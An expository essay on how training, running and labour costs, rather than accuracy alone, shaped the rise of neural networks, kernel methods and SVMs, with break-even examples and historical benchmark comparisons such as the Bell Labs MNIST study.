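# How cost and tractability decide which machine learning methods win in practice

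## Why "the best method" depends on what things cost

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects messages that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a training procedure searches for a rule that separates the two and also works on new messages. A family of such procedures is called a *method*. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012), Pedro Domingos estimated that there were thousands of methods and that researchers published hundreds more each year. Very few have spread widely. Since 1986, those few have been, in rough order, neural networks, kernel methods, random forests and boosted trees, and then neural networks again, in the form called transformers.

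The list may be this short because the successful methods made fewer errors than the rest, or because they were practical with the computers, data and skills of their day. Domingos justified machine learning as a whole on similar practical grounds, arguing that learning from examples is often cost-effective where writing the program by hand is not.

Engineers tend to be familiar with the argument from cost. Physics limits what people can build, and economics largely determines which of those things they do build. Billy Vaughn Koen, an American engineer who wrote about engineering as a way of thinking, defined the engineering method as a strategy for causing the best change in a poorly understood situation within the available resources. The best design may therefore change with the budget.

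The railway engineer Arthur Mellen Wellington wrote in *The Economic Theory of the Location of Railways* (1887) that engineering means "doing that well with one dollar, which any bungler can do with two". The book is about choosing railway routes, and its principles are still in use. Engineering News-Record (2024) quotes a University of Illinois professor who cites them to explain how sophisticated a train control system a railway chooses to install.

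Wellington stressed money because bad routes are hard to notice. Designers find out about a bad bridge when it falls down and a bad boiler when it explodes, but a badly routed railway still carries its trains safely and only costs more than it should. Machine learning often has the same problem. Two methods may sort email equally well even though one needs ten times as much computing, and nobody could tell that from the sorted email.

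Wellington also allowed for exceptions, which he classed as inventions. The locomotive, the truss bridge and the steel rail do not fit the definition because the bungler could not have produced them at any price. The same exception applies to learning methods. Where only one method can do a task, it has no cheaper rival, so cost explains little about why people chose it.

### The main families of methods

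A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights, usually by many small corrections, until the outputs come close to the right answers. During training, the inner layers learn to compute a useful description of the input. Researchers call this feature learning, and it can spare the engineer from designing that description by hand.

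Kernel methods predict by comparing a new case with stored training examples, using a similarity function (the kernel) that the engineer chooses in advance. The best-known kernel classifier is the support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible margin.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than a certain sum, and follows a branch for each result until it reaches a prediction. Two samples of the same data can produce very different trees, so practitioners usually combine many of them. A random forest averages the predictions of trees each trained on a random sample of the data and features, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

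A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as sentences. It uses an operation called attention, through which each position in the sequence can use information from every other position. Most large language models today are transformers.

No method in this list could be best at everything. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems establish that, averaged over all possible functions, no method beats random guessing. Machine learning works because real problems come from a much narrower set, but Domingos reported that the best method still varied from one application to the next. He also thought that methods differ less than they appear to. Most put nearby examples in the same class, and two methods can draw quite different boundaries while agreeing wherever examples actually occur. If he is right, the candidates will often be about equally accurate, and people can choose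 between them on cost.

Some differences between methods are fundamental, but even these can be differences in the computing resources they need. One example is checking whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones. According to Domingos, an SVM that combines kernels centred on training examples needs 2ⁿ kernels to represent this function, which is more than a billion for 30 bits. A model with more layers can represent the same function at a size proportional to *n*. Both can represent it in principle, but the SVM soon becomes too large for a computer as *n* grows.

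### What a method costs

A learning method has five main costs. The first is examples, which somebody must collect and, for many tasks, label with the right answers. The second is computing time for training, and the third is memory to hold the data, the model and the intermediate results. The fourth is the running cost, which is the time, memory and money spent on predictions once the model is in service. The fifth is skilled labour for cleaning data, designing features and tuning, which means adjusting a method's settings until it performs well.

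Domingos called human time the biggest bottleneck in machine learning, ahead of data and computing. He observed that newcomers are surprised by how little of a project is spent on training, since most of the work goes into gathering and cleaning data and into trial and error with features. Research papers usually compare methods on accuracy and computing cost, because human effort is harder to measure. This makes the cost explanation difficult to test, since published research has the least information about labour, which may be the largest cost.

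In the Netflix Prize, the labour needed to use the winning method seems to have outweighed its accuracy. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a ten percent improvement in its recommendation system, and a team won in 2009 by blending hundreds of predictive models. Netflix never put the winning blend into service. FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* quotes the company's explanation that the additional accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The case is not clear-cut, because Netflix added that its attention had by then moved to other aspects of personalisation, and it did adopt other algorithms from the competition.

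The balance between these costs varies enormously. A small firm may spend almost everything on one engineer's salary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers. Research and development can include experiments and models not yet on sale, so these figures do not give the ratio of training cost to running cost for any one model. They do show that running costs don't always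 dominate a developer's budget, even when its models are heavily used.

### Binding constraints and tractability

The resource that runs out first limits the result and is called the *binding constraint*. A clinic with 300 labelled scans and an idle computer will gain little from a faster computer, because it lacks labelled scans. Theorists later turned this idea into a formal model of learning on a fixed budget.

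The resource that most limits machine learning changes over time. Domingos listed training data, time and memory as the three scarce resources, and judged that data tended to be the bottleneck in the 1980s and that time often was by 2012. By then, enormous amounts of data went unused because nobody had time to process them. More data should allow more complex classifiers, but people ended up using simple ones because the complex ones took too long to train.

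A shortage of data can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Domingos described an artificial test in which each example had 64 yes-or-no features and a randomly generated set of "if-then" rules determined its class. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes, a very simple method that treats each feature as separate evidence, was more accurate on average over 100 runs than a program that learns rules, even though the problem should have suited the rule learner. Naive Bayes levelled off at around 70% accuracy, and the rule learner overtook it only when examples became plentiful. The crossover point is specific to this artificial problem, but Domingos considered such reversals common.

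Computing is the most likely binding constraint for the largest AI developers in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes Anthropic's success as dependent on access to computing. The spending plan is a fair sign that the company expects to run short of it, but doesn't prove that computing is the binding constraint, because companies also buy ahead of demand.

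*Tractability*, a related idea, is how reliably people can make a method work with the time, skill and equipment they have. It is different from power. Many methods have been proven able to approximate any function, but Domingos warned against taking much comfort from this, because with finite data, time and memory a standard method can learn only a tiny subset of those functions. Sophisticated methods also tend to have more settings to adjust, so Domingos advised trying the simplest methods first, such as naive Bayes before more elaborate classifiers. A team without a specialist may get worse results from a more powerful method than from a weaker one, in which case the weaker one is the better choice.

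### A break-even example

Suppose a company is choosing between two methods that make equally good predictions. Method A costs $1,000 to train and $1 per thousand predictions. Method B costs $100 to train and $10 per thousand predictions. (The figures are invented.) The total bill depends on how much the company uses the model:

| Predictions | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,010 | $200 |
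| 100,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | $10,100 |

The two methods cost the same in total at 100,000 predictions, which is the $900 difference in training cost divided by the $9 difference in running cost per thousand predictions. B is cheaper below that volume and A is cheaper above it, so choosing the better method requires an estimate of how many predictions it will make.

Changes in price can move the break-even point. If training becomes half as expensive and running costs stay the same, the point falls to 50,000 predictions, which favours A. If every price halves, the point does not move, so the change favours neither method for a buyer who can afford both. But a buyer with only $600, who could not train A at the old price, can do so at the new one. Labour costs also affect the break-even point, which rises to about 322,000 predictions if A also needs $2,000 of a specialist's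 time.

The same calculation can include accuracy. Suppose A makes 20 errors per thousand predictions, B makes 30, and each error costs the company $1. B's errors then cost $10 more per thousand predictions than A's, and the break-even point drops to about 47,000 predictions. If each error costs $100, as it might in medicine or lending, the break-even point drops below 900, and A is cheaper for almost any serious use. If the error rates are swapped and each error costs $1, A costs $31 per thousand predictions and B costs $30. Since A also costs more to train, B is then cheaper at any volume. The value of a gain in accuracy depends on what errors cost, so it is harder than it first appears to separate explanations based on accuracy from those based on cost.

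The arithmetic is easier than finding the right numbers to put into it. Wellington deliberately kept mathematics out of his railway book because he thought it invaluable when the premises are fixed but dangerous when the difficulty lies in "the multiplicity and dubiousness of the premises themselves". A company that hasn't launched its product rarely knows how many predictions it will need, and it may not know what an error costs.

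*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to this combined price for language models. A model's cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem divided by the probability that the attempt is correct. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs two cents per correct answer. If a model never succeeds, as with Wellington's locomotive, the cost is infinite.

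Erol and colleagues compared ten models on six sets of problems, assuming that the user could always hire a human expert where that was cheaper. Five of the models were each the cheapest on at least one set. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem, while OpenAI's o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning, cost about $0.02, some 400 times as much. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 compared with $15.33 for the small model.

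These results support the general point, but with some limits. They compare products that use broadly the same method, and they count only the prices users pay, not what developers spent on training. The formula also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer, which is easy in arithmetic but much harder in law or medicine. The ranking was also short-lived, because the lowest available cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, so an economical choice could soon become wasteful.

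There are four competing explanations for why one method displaces another. The first is accuracy, where the winner makes fewer errors on the problems people care about. The second is cost, where the winner reaches an acceptable error rate with less of whatever is scarce at the time. This fits the conclusion of the researcher Rich Sutton, quoted by Michael Nielsen, that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective by a large margin. The third is luck, where a method wins because it happens to suit the chips and software already available. The fourth is lock-in or fashion, where a method stays dominant because switching has become expensive or because researchers copy one another.

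## 1986 to 1995: similar error rates at very different costs

Between 1989 and 1995, several laboratories compared methods on the same data and the same computer, measuring both their errors and their use of time and memory. Both measurements are needed to judge whether accuracy or computing requirements better explain a method's success. Most of the laboratories found that very different methods made about the same number of errors, but the time and memory they needed differed by factors of ten, a hundred or more.

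Neural networks were the fashionable method when this work began. Marks (2010), in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*, reports that the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published more papers on neural networks in 1988 than in the three previous years combined. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* described courses that had to turn students away and a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, that suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years. Marks gives John Hopfield much of the credit for the revival, but Hopfield worked on a different kind of network, and most people adopted backpropagation as their training procedure.

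### Backpropagation

A network with inner layers is hard to train because the examples give the right answer only for the last layer. Nobody knows in advance what the inner units, called hidden units, should compute. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that calculates how much each weight affects the error, including the weights deep inside the network. In the forward pass, the network computes its output for an example, one layer at a time. The error is

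E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

where y is the output of a unit in the last layer, d is the output it should have had, and the sum covers all such units. The backward pass starts from the differences y − d and works back towards the input. At each layer it uses the chain rule of calculus to find ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as a weight w changes. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step.

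A backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes, so a single correction takes little computation, but training requires many of them. In one demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations.

In "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams preferred backpropagation to methods that also use second derivatives of the error. Those methods needed fewer steps, but backpropagation was much simpler and would suit parallel hardware. They acknowledged that training could get stuck at a poor solution, but said they had seen this only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and that adding a few more usually fixed it. Backpropagation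 was therefore fairly tractable for anyone who could run a network somewhat larger than the problem required.

### Fifteen classifiers on one workstation

In *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* (1989), Lee and Lippmann complained that researchers paid too much attention to backpropagation and to error rates. They programmed eight classifiers on the same Sun 3/110 workstation. Two used backpropagation, and the others included a decision tree, a simple statistical model and the k-nearest-neighbour method, which stores every training example and gives a new case the most common class among the *k* closest examples.

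They tried all eight on four problems. Two were artificial, with two input measurements each. The other two used recorded speech, one to recognise seven spoken digits from 22 measurements of the sound and the other to recognise ten vowels from two measurements. Only three of the 32 error rates differed substantially from the average for the problem. The statistical model did badly on an artificial problem whose shape it could not represent. The decision tree did unusually well on the same problem, which happened to suit it, and badly on the spoken digits, where it had only ten training examples per digit.

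Training time, memory use and classification speed varied much more than error rates. Nearest neighbour trained many orders of magnitude faster than the other methods, since training only means storing the examples, but it used the most memory and was among the slowest at classifying. Backpropagation often took the longest to train and needed a moderate amount of memory. The decision tree classified many orders of magnitude faster than the others because it makes only a few numerical comparisons, but it had the most complicated training program.

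Lee and Lippmann measured that complication by counting lines of code, a crude but rare measure of skilled labour. They also found that a version of backpropagation that adjusts its own step sizes trained no faster than the standard version with a carefully chosen step, though it saved the engineer the work of choosing one.

They concluded that "a classifier that is 'best' can not be meaningfully determined" without knowing the practical constraints or assigning an explicit cost to each aspect of performance. A telephone company that must classify speech instantly might choose the tree, while someone whose data change every day might choose nearest neighbour because it can add new examples without retraining.

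The evidence for equal error rates is weaker than it looks because the tests were small. With 330 test vowels and an error rate of 20%, for example, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a classifier could be usefully better than its rivals without the test clearly showing it. Lee and Lippmann also used the test data to choose the size of each classifier, which biases the error rates somewhat downward. The classifiers differed greatly in the computing resources they needed, but the absolute amounts were small. Even the largest needed only a few thousand bytes of memory, which would hardly have affected anyone's choice of method in 1989.

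In 1990, Ng and Lippmann's *A Comparative Study of the Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* tested seven more classifiers on the same tasks and the same model of workstation. By a stricter statistical test, error rates differed significantly on only one of the four problems, the spoken digits. Ng and Lippmann therefore claimed equal accuracy only for classifiers that are powerful enough for the problem, carefully tuned, and given enough training data. When training data are scarce, the choice of method can affect accuracy a great deal.

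They also found that classifiers that used less memory generally took longer to train. On the vowels, a classifier that summarised the data as a mixture of bell curves needed a twentieth of the memory of one that stored the examples in a searchable tree, but took ten times as long to train. Training is partly a way of compressing the examples, and without that compression the classifier has to store them in full.

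### Handwritten digits

Results on small speech problems might not carry over to commercial ones, so the same question came up again for reading handwritten digits, a task useful to post offices and banks. Lee (1991), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks*, found similarly low error rates for a specially designed backpropagation network, for nearest neighbour and for a radial basis function network, which measures how close an input lies to a set of stored centres. This contradicted some researchers' view that specially designed neural networks might be uniquely accurate at the task. The backpropagation network was the best overall on memory and speed, but the slowest to train. It also tended to identify marks that were not digits as digits, a fault that an error rate on digits would not reveal.

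Error rates were less similar in a comparison at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Comparison of Handprinted Digit Classifiers*, Grother and Candela (1993) trained a range of classifiers on 7,480 digits and tested them on 23,140 from different writers. The best nearest-neighbour method had an error rate of 2.5% and the standard neural network 4.3%, a difference far too large to be chance with that many test digits. The network was much faster, classifying 250 digits per second against 13. These speeds exclude the time needed to convert each image into a short list of features, which took longer than the classification itself, so the gap between two complete systems would have been narrower.

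By Grother and Candela's figures, the network is nearly twenty times faster than nearest neighbour. For every thousand digits, it saves about 73 seconds of computing but makes 18 more errors, so by the break-even method it is cheaper only if an error costs less than about four seconds of workstation time. If a workstation cost $20,000 and ran without stopping for three years (invented figures), four seconds would cost less than a tenth of a cent. A misread digit on an envelope or a cheque surely costs more than that. Grother and Candela expected computing requirements to keep many published techniques out of commercial products, but on this estimate nearest neighbour would be the better buy unless digits arrived faster than the available machines could read them.

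### The Bell Labs comparison

The most detailed study of this period came from AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared a range of classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that the team had assembled from NIST's data, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The paper reports each classifier's error rate, training time, time to classify a digit and memory use. All times were measured on or converted to a Sparc 10 workstation.

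Several of the classifiers were convolutional networks from the laboratory's LeNet series. A convolutional network detects small features, such as short edges, by applying the same few weights at every position in the image. The soft-margin classifier was an early SVM that could tolerate some wrongly labelled examples.

| Classifier | Test error | Training time (days) | Seconds per digit | Memory (MB) |
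|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Boosted LeNet 4 (three networks) | 0.7% | 35 | about 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.4% | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour, tangent distance | 1.1% | 0 | 2 | 25 |
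| Soft-margin classifier | 1.1% | 10 | 2 | 11 |

(The original chart gives 0.5 seconds per digit for boosted LeNet 4. The text puts its cost at 1.75 times that of LeNet 4, which comes to about 0.05 seconds, so the chart probably contains a misprint.)

Three methods had an error rate of 1.1%: LeNet 4, the soft-margin classifier, and the tangent-distance method, which ignores small shifts and distortions when it compares images. One workstation could read 120,000 digits an hour with LeNet 4 and 1,800 with the soft-margin classifier. A bank reading ten million digits a day would have needed four workstations running around the clock for LeNet 4, or 232 for the soft-margin classifier. At an assumed price of $20,000 per workstation, the equipment would have cost $80,000 for LeNet 4 and more than $4.6 million for the soft-margin classifier.

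For jobs of fewer than about 175,000 digits, the soft-margin classifier would have used less computer time in total than LeNet 4. LeNet 4 took four days longer to train but was 1.97 seconds faster on each digit, so it needed about that many digits to make up the difference. It could process them in an hour and a half, and a post office or a large bank would have passed that number on the first day.

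### Why the running costs differed

LeNet 4 had about 17,000 adjustable weights, which take up 0.068 MB at four bytes each. Once trained, the network runs without the training examples. The soft-margin classifier kept about 25,000 of the 60,000 training images, the ones that determined the boundaries between digits. At 400 pixels per image and one byte per pixel, those images alone take up 10 MB.

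The difference in speed has the same cause. LeNet 4 needed about 260,000 multiplications and additions to read a digit. The soft-margin classifier compares each new image with 25,000 stored ones, at 400 pixels each, which takes about ten million multiplications. A follow-up study, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), reports that an ordinary SVM needs about 14 million operations per digit on this task. That is 54 times as many as LeNet 4 needed, close to the 67-fold difference in measured time.

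The networks took less computation to run but more work to design, and the table leaves out that work. Their designers built in the knowledge that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature can appear anywhere in an image, and they arrived at LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 through a series of experiments and an analysis of earlier mistakes. The soft-margin classifier used no such knowledge. It would have done equally well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way, which LeCun and colleagues called "most remarkable". Nearest neighbour needed even less, with no training time and, as they put it, "no brain on the part of the designer". A team with a new kind of data, and without years to spend on a specialised network, could reasonably have preferred an SVM even though it took more computation to run.

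The study also measured how many doubtful digits each method had to reject, which a postal system could send to a person, to get the error rate on the remaining digits down to 0.5%. LeNet 4 and the soft-margin classifier each had to reject 1.8% of the test digits, tangent distance 1.9%, and boosted LeNet 4 only 0.5%. For every thousand digits, the boosted network would therefore leave a clerk 13 fewer to read than a single LeNet 4 would, but would need about 22 more seconds of computing. The savings in wages would justify the extra computing almost anywhere, though this could count as an advantage in either accuracy or cost.

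The same difficulty affects the whole study, because the lowest error rates, 0.7% and 0.9%, also belonged to neural networks, and a buyer who cared only about accuracy would have picked one too. Their lead over the soft-margin classifier was small, given that each figure was uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, and both networks had trained on extra images the laboratory had made by distorting the originals. The distortions may not explain much of the lead, since LeCun and colleagues later measured 0.95% for LeNet 5 without them. The study also came from one laboratory, which tested its own networks on one small problem. Bias towards the networks is less of a worry because Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the soft-margin classifier, were co-authors.

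### Training time and the size of the data

LeCun and colleagues considered training time interesting to designers but "almost irrelevant to the customer". A company can install one trained digit reader in any number of machines, and together they read far more digits than the break-even point requires. By 1998 a system built around LeNet 5 was reading millions of cheques a month for American banks.

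Training time mattered much more in deciding which methods existed at all. According to the 1995 paper, LeNet 1 had suited the technology of five years earlier. A network as complex as LeNet 5 would then have needed several months of training and more data than anyone at the laboratory had, so it was "not even considered". LeCun and colleagues later reduced the training estimate to several weeks. Because accuracy comparisons cover only methods that were practical to try, a table of error rates from 1990 would have omitted LeNet 5, and a reader might have taken LeNet 1's accuracy for the limit of what neural networks could do.

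Training data and computing power both quickly became less of a constraint. The laboratory's earlier collection of postcode digits had 7,064 training images, and its researchers found themselves "starved for training data" as their classifiers improved. MNIST had more than eight times as many training images. Training LeNet 5 took 20 days on the Sparc 10 in the 1995 study and two to three days on a single processor of a Silicon Graphics server in the 1998 study, although the training runs may not have been identical. In 1998 the researchers also used computing in place of newly labelled data. They generated 540,000 distorted copies of the MNIST images, and LeNet 5's error rate fell from 0.95% to 0.8%.

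LeCun and colleagues predicted from these trends that the advantage of neural networks in speed and memory would become "more striking" as training databases grew. A classifier that keeps training examples will tend to keep more of them when there are more to choose from, which makes each prediction slower. A network's speed and memory use depend on how many weights its designer gives it. Designers do enlarge their networks to take advantage of more data, as the step from LeNet 1 to LeNet 5 shows, but they can choose how much larger to make them.

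The 1998 study repeated the forecast, but it also contained the best evidence against relying on the speed gap measured in 1995. Chris Burges had found a way to replace an SVM's stored images with a much smaller set that gave nearly the same answers. His reduced version had an error rate of 1.1% and needed about 650,000 operations per digit, down from 14 million and only about 60% more than LeNet 5. Within three years, a better algorithm had removed most of the SVM's speed disadvantage without relying on cheaper computing.

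## 1992 to 2006: why kernel methods displaced neural networks

In the Bell Labs measurements, the soft-margin SVM was no more accurate than LeNet 4 and took 67 times as long to classify a digit. Yet over the following decade, machine learning researchers turned to SVMs and other kernel methods and lost interest in neural networks. The most plausible cost-based explanation is that an SVM took less skilled labour to train. Once the user has chosen a kernel and one or two settings, a standard program will find the SVM's single best solution. This saved a lot of work on data sets of a few thousand examples, which a workstation could handle in minutes. But memory and training time grew so quickly with the number of examples that nobody could have trained an exact SVM on a million of them in a reasonable time.

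### How a support vector machine works

Suppose that each example is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and predicts the class from the sign of the result. If one straight boundary separates the two classes, many others usually do too. An SVM chooses the boundary with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. If the nearest examples on the two sides have f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the widest strip belongs to the shortest w:

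minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Suppose one negative example lies at −1 on a line and two positive examples lie at 1 and 3. The best boundary is at 0, in the middle of the empty strip from −1 to 1. Moving the point at 3 to 300 would not change the boundary, because only the examples at the edges of the strip, called support vectors, determine it.

Training programs usually solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown per example instead of one per feature. Each constraint gets a weight αᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and substituting these back leaves

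maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

This is a quadratic program, because each term in the objective multiplies at most two unknowns and the constraints are linear. For the three points, the solution gives a weight of ½ to the points at −1 and 1, and zero to the point at 3. Every example that is not a support vector gets a weight of zero, so the trained classifier can discard it.

The dual uses the examples only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, used this to obtain curved boundaries with little computation. A straight line cannot separate points inside a circle from points outside it, but a linear boundary can if each point (x₁, x₂) also has x₁² and x₂² as features, because the circle x₁² + x₂² = r² is linear in those features. The number of such features grows rapidly with the degree of the polynomial.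 An image of 256 pixels has about 33,000 features at degree two and about 10¹⁶ at degree seven, which would take up 40,000 terabytes at four bytes each.

Boser and colleagues never computed the features, because a simple function of the original numbers gives the same products. With two variables, one such function is K(x, z) = (x·z + 1)². Multiplying it out gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + 1)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂,

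which is the product of two lists of six features, where the list for x is (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the long way gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 36. The short way gives x·z = 5 and (5 + 1)² = 36. For a 256-pixel image and degree seven, the short way takes 256 multiplications and a seventh power. The function K is the kernel, and replacing xᵢ·xⱼ with K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is known as the kernel trick.

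Real classes often overlap, so no boundary separates them completely. Finding the boundary that misclassifies the fewest training examples is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) instead penalised the total size of the margin violations. The user sets the strength of the penalty, C, and the only change to the dual problem is that no weight may exceed C. The standard SVM therefore uses this soft margin partly because minimising the number of errors is intractable.

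Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial kernels on 7,300 digits from American mail, with 2,000 more for testing:

| Degree of polynomial | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about 10⁹ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

The classifier worked on new digits even though it had 10¹⁶ features and only 7,300 training examples, which should have led it to memorise the training data. One reason is that few examples became support vectors. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so the new classifier still gets the removed example right. If this test is repeated for every example, the error rate can't exceed the share of examples that are support vectors, however many features there are. This made the method very attractive to people with little data. Guyon,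 Boser and Vapnik presented the wide margin as a way to train complex classifiers on small data sets, when such classifiers usually needed huge ones.

Two decision-tree programs misclassified 16% and 17% of the same postal digits, the best ordinary network misclassified 6.6%, and LeNet 1 misclassified 5.1%. The SVM made fewer errors than LeNet 1, but with 2,000 test digits the difference could be due to chance. Cortes and Vapnik had also centred, straightened and smoothed the images first. They reported that the SVM trained faster than LeNet 1.

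### How convexity saved labour

The SVM's training problem is convex, so a program that keeps improving its solution will reach the best one, wherever it starts. Different programs given the same data, kernel and value of C will therefore produce the same classifier. Boser and colleagues considered this an important advantage over methods whose results depend on starting conditions or on settings that are difficult to control. It also let specialists in optimisation work separately from users. Bottou and Lin point out in *Support Vector Machine Solvers* that people could choose a training program purely by its computing requirements, because the program did not affect the answer.

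Training a neural network involved many more decisions than training a kernel method. The engineer had to choose the number of layers and units, the range of the random starting weights, the step size and a schedule for reducing it. The error surface could have many valleys, called local minima, and the starting weights affected which one the network ended up in. LeNet 4 took 14 days to train, so trying five step sizes one after another would have taken ten weeks. Experienced people knew which choices tended to work. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), which followed a 1996 workshop talk called "The BackPropagation CookBook", collected practical tricks and explained why they worked.

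Mistakes were also harder to find in a neural network than in an SVM. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt warned in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that a network with a programming error sometimes gives reasonable results, because the learning procedure partly makes up for the error. They wrote a separate test program to catch such errors and said it had saved them considerable work. An SVM has a built-in test, since checking a simple condition on each example in turn shows whether the solution is the best one.

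The SVM still had settings to choose, but a computer could choose them. A popular kernel was the Gaussian, K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which leaves two numbers to set, γ and C. A user could try ten values of each and judge all 100 combinations by cross-validation, training five times and testing each time on a different fifth of the data. That makes 500 training runs. In tests by John Platt of Microsoft on a 1998 personal computer, one run with 4,781 examples took about two and a half minutes, so the whole search would take about 20 hours, unattended. With 32,562 examples, one run took more than two hours, and the search would take about 45 days. The SVM therefore replaced labour with computing, but this was worthwhile only when the data set was small.

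Convexity saved labour in training, but the user still had to design the features and choose the kernel, while a convolutional network could learn its own features. In *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, Hsu, Chang and Lin observed that people considered SVMs easier to use than neural networks, but that beginners often got unsatisfactory results at first because they missed simple steps.

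Researchers also needed good software to benefit from this saving. Six years after the work of Boser and colleagues, Platt (1998) noted in *Sequential Minimal Optimization* that only a small group of researchers used SVMs, and suggested that this was because the training programs were too slow, and too hard for an average engineer to write. A convex problem is guaranteed to have a best solution that a program can recognise, but someone must still write a program that finds it within the available memory.

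### The price in memory and time

The dual contains a kernel value for every pair of examples, so *n* examples give a matrix of *n*² values. The time to solve the problem directly grows even faster. Bottou and Lin explain that when S support vectors have weights below the limit C, finding those weights means solving S linear equations, which takes about S³ operations, and S tends to grow in proportion to *n*. The table assumes four bytes per value and, for illustration, a machine that solves the problem for 1,000 examples in one second.

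| Examples | Memory for the matrix | Time if it grows as *n*³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 400 MB | 17 minutes |
| 60,000 | 14.4 GB | 2.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 TB | 32 years |

Memory was the first limit. Platt calculated that, at eight bytes per value, the matrix would no longer fit into 128 MB beyond 4,000 examples. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing only half of it would have raised that limit to about 5,700, still far below the 60,000 images in MNIST.

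Boser and colleagues had used a method called chunking to get around the problem. The program solves the dual for a small part of the data, keeps the support vectors, adds examples that violate the margin, and solves again until no violations remain. They reported that training a boundary took less than five minutes on a data set of several thousand examples. But chunking still needs a matrix for all the support vectors at once, and noisy data produce many of them.

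Platt's algorithm, Sequential Minimal Optimization (SMO), needs no stored matrix. It changes only two of the weights α at a time, the smallest number possible, because a change to a single weight would break the rule that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. With the other weights fixed, the two must move along a short line segment, and a formula gives the best point on it:

α₂ (new) = α₂ + y₂(E₁ − E₂)/(K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂).

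Here E₁ and E₂ are the current errors f(x) − y on the two examples, and K₁₂ is the kernel value for the pair. The program cuts the result back if it falls outside the permitted range, adjusts α₁ to match, and moves on to another pair that violates the conditions for an optimal solution. It needs many more steps than chunking, but each step takes very little computation. Memory use grows only in proportion to *n*, and the core of the program fits into a short piece of C code. An engineer no longer needed a quadratic programming package or the skill to tune one.

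*Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical* (Joachims, 1998) described SVMlight, a related program that can change more than two weights at once. It sets aside examples whose weights seem to have settled and keeps recently used kernel values in free memory. On a collection of medical abstracts, raising the memory for these values from 2 MB to 80 MB made training 2.8 times as fast.

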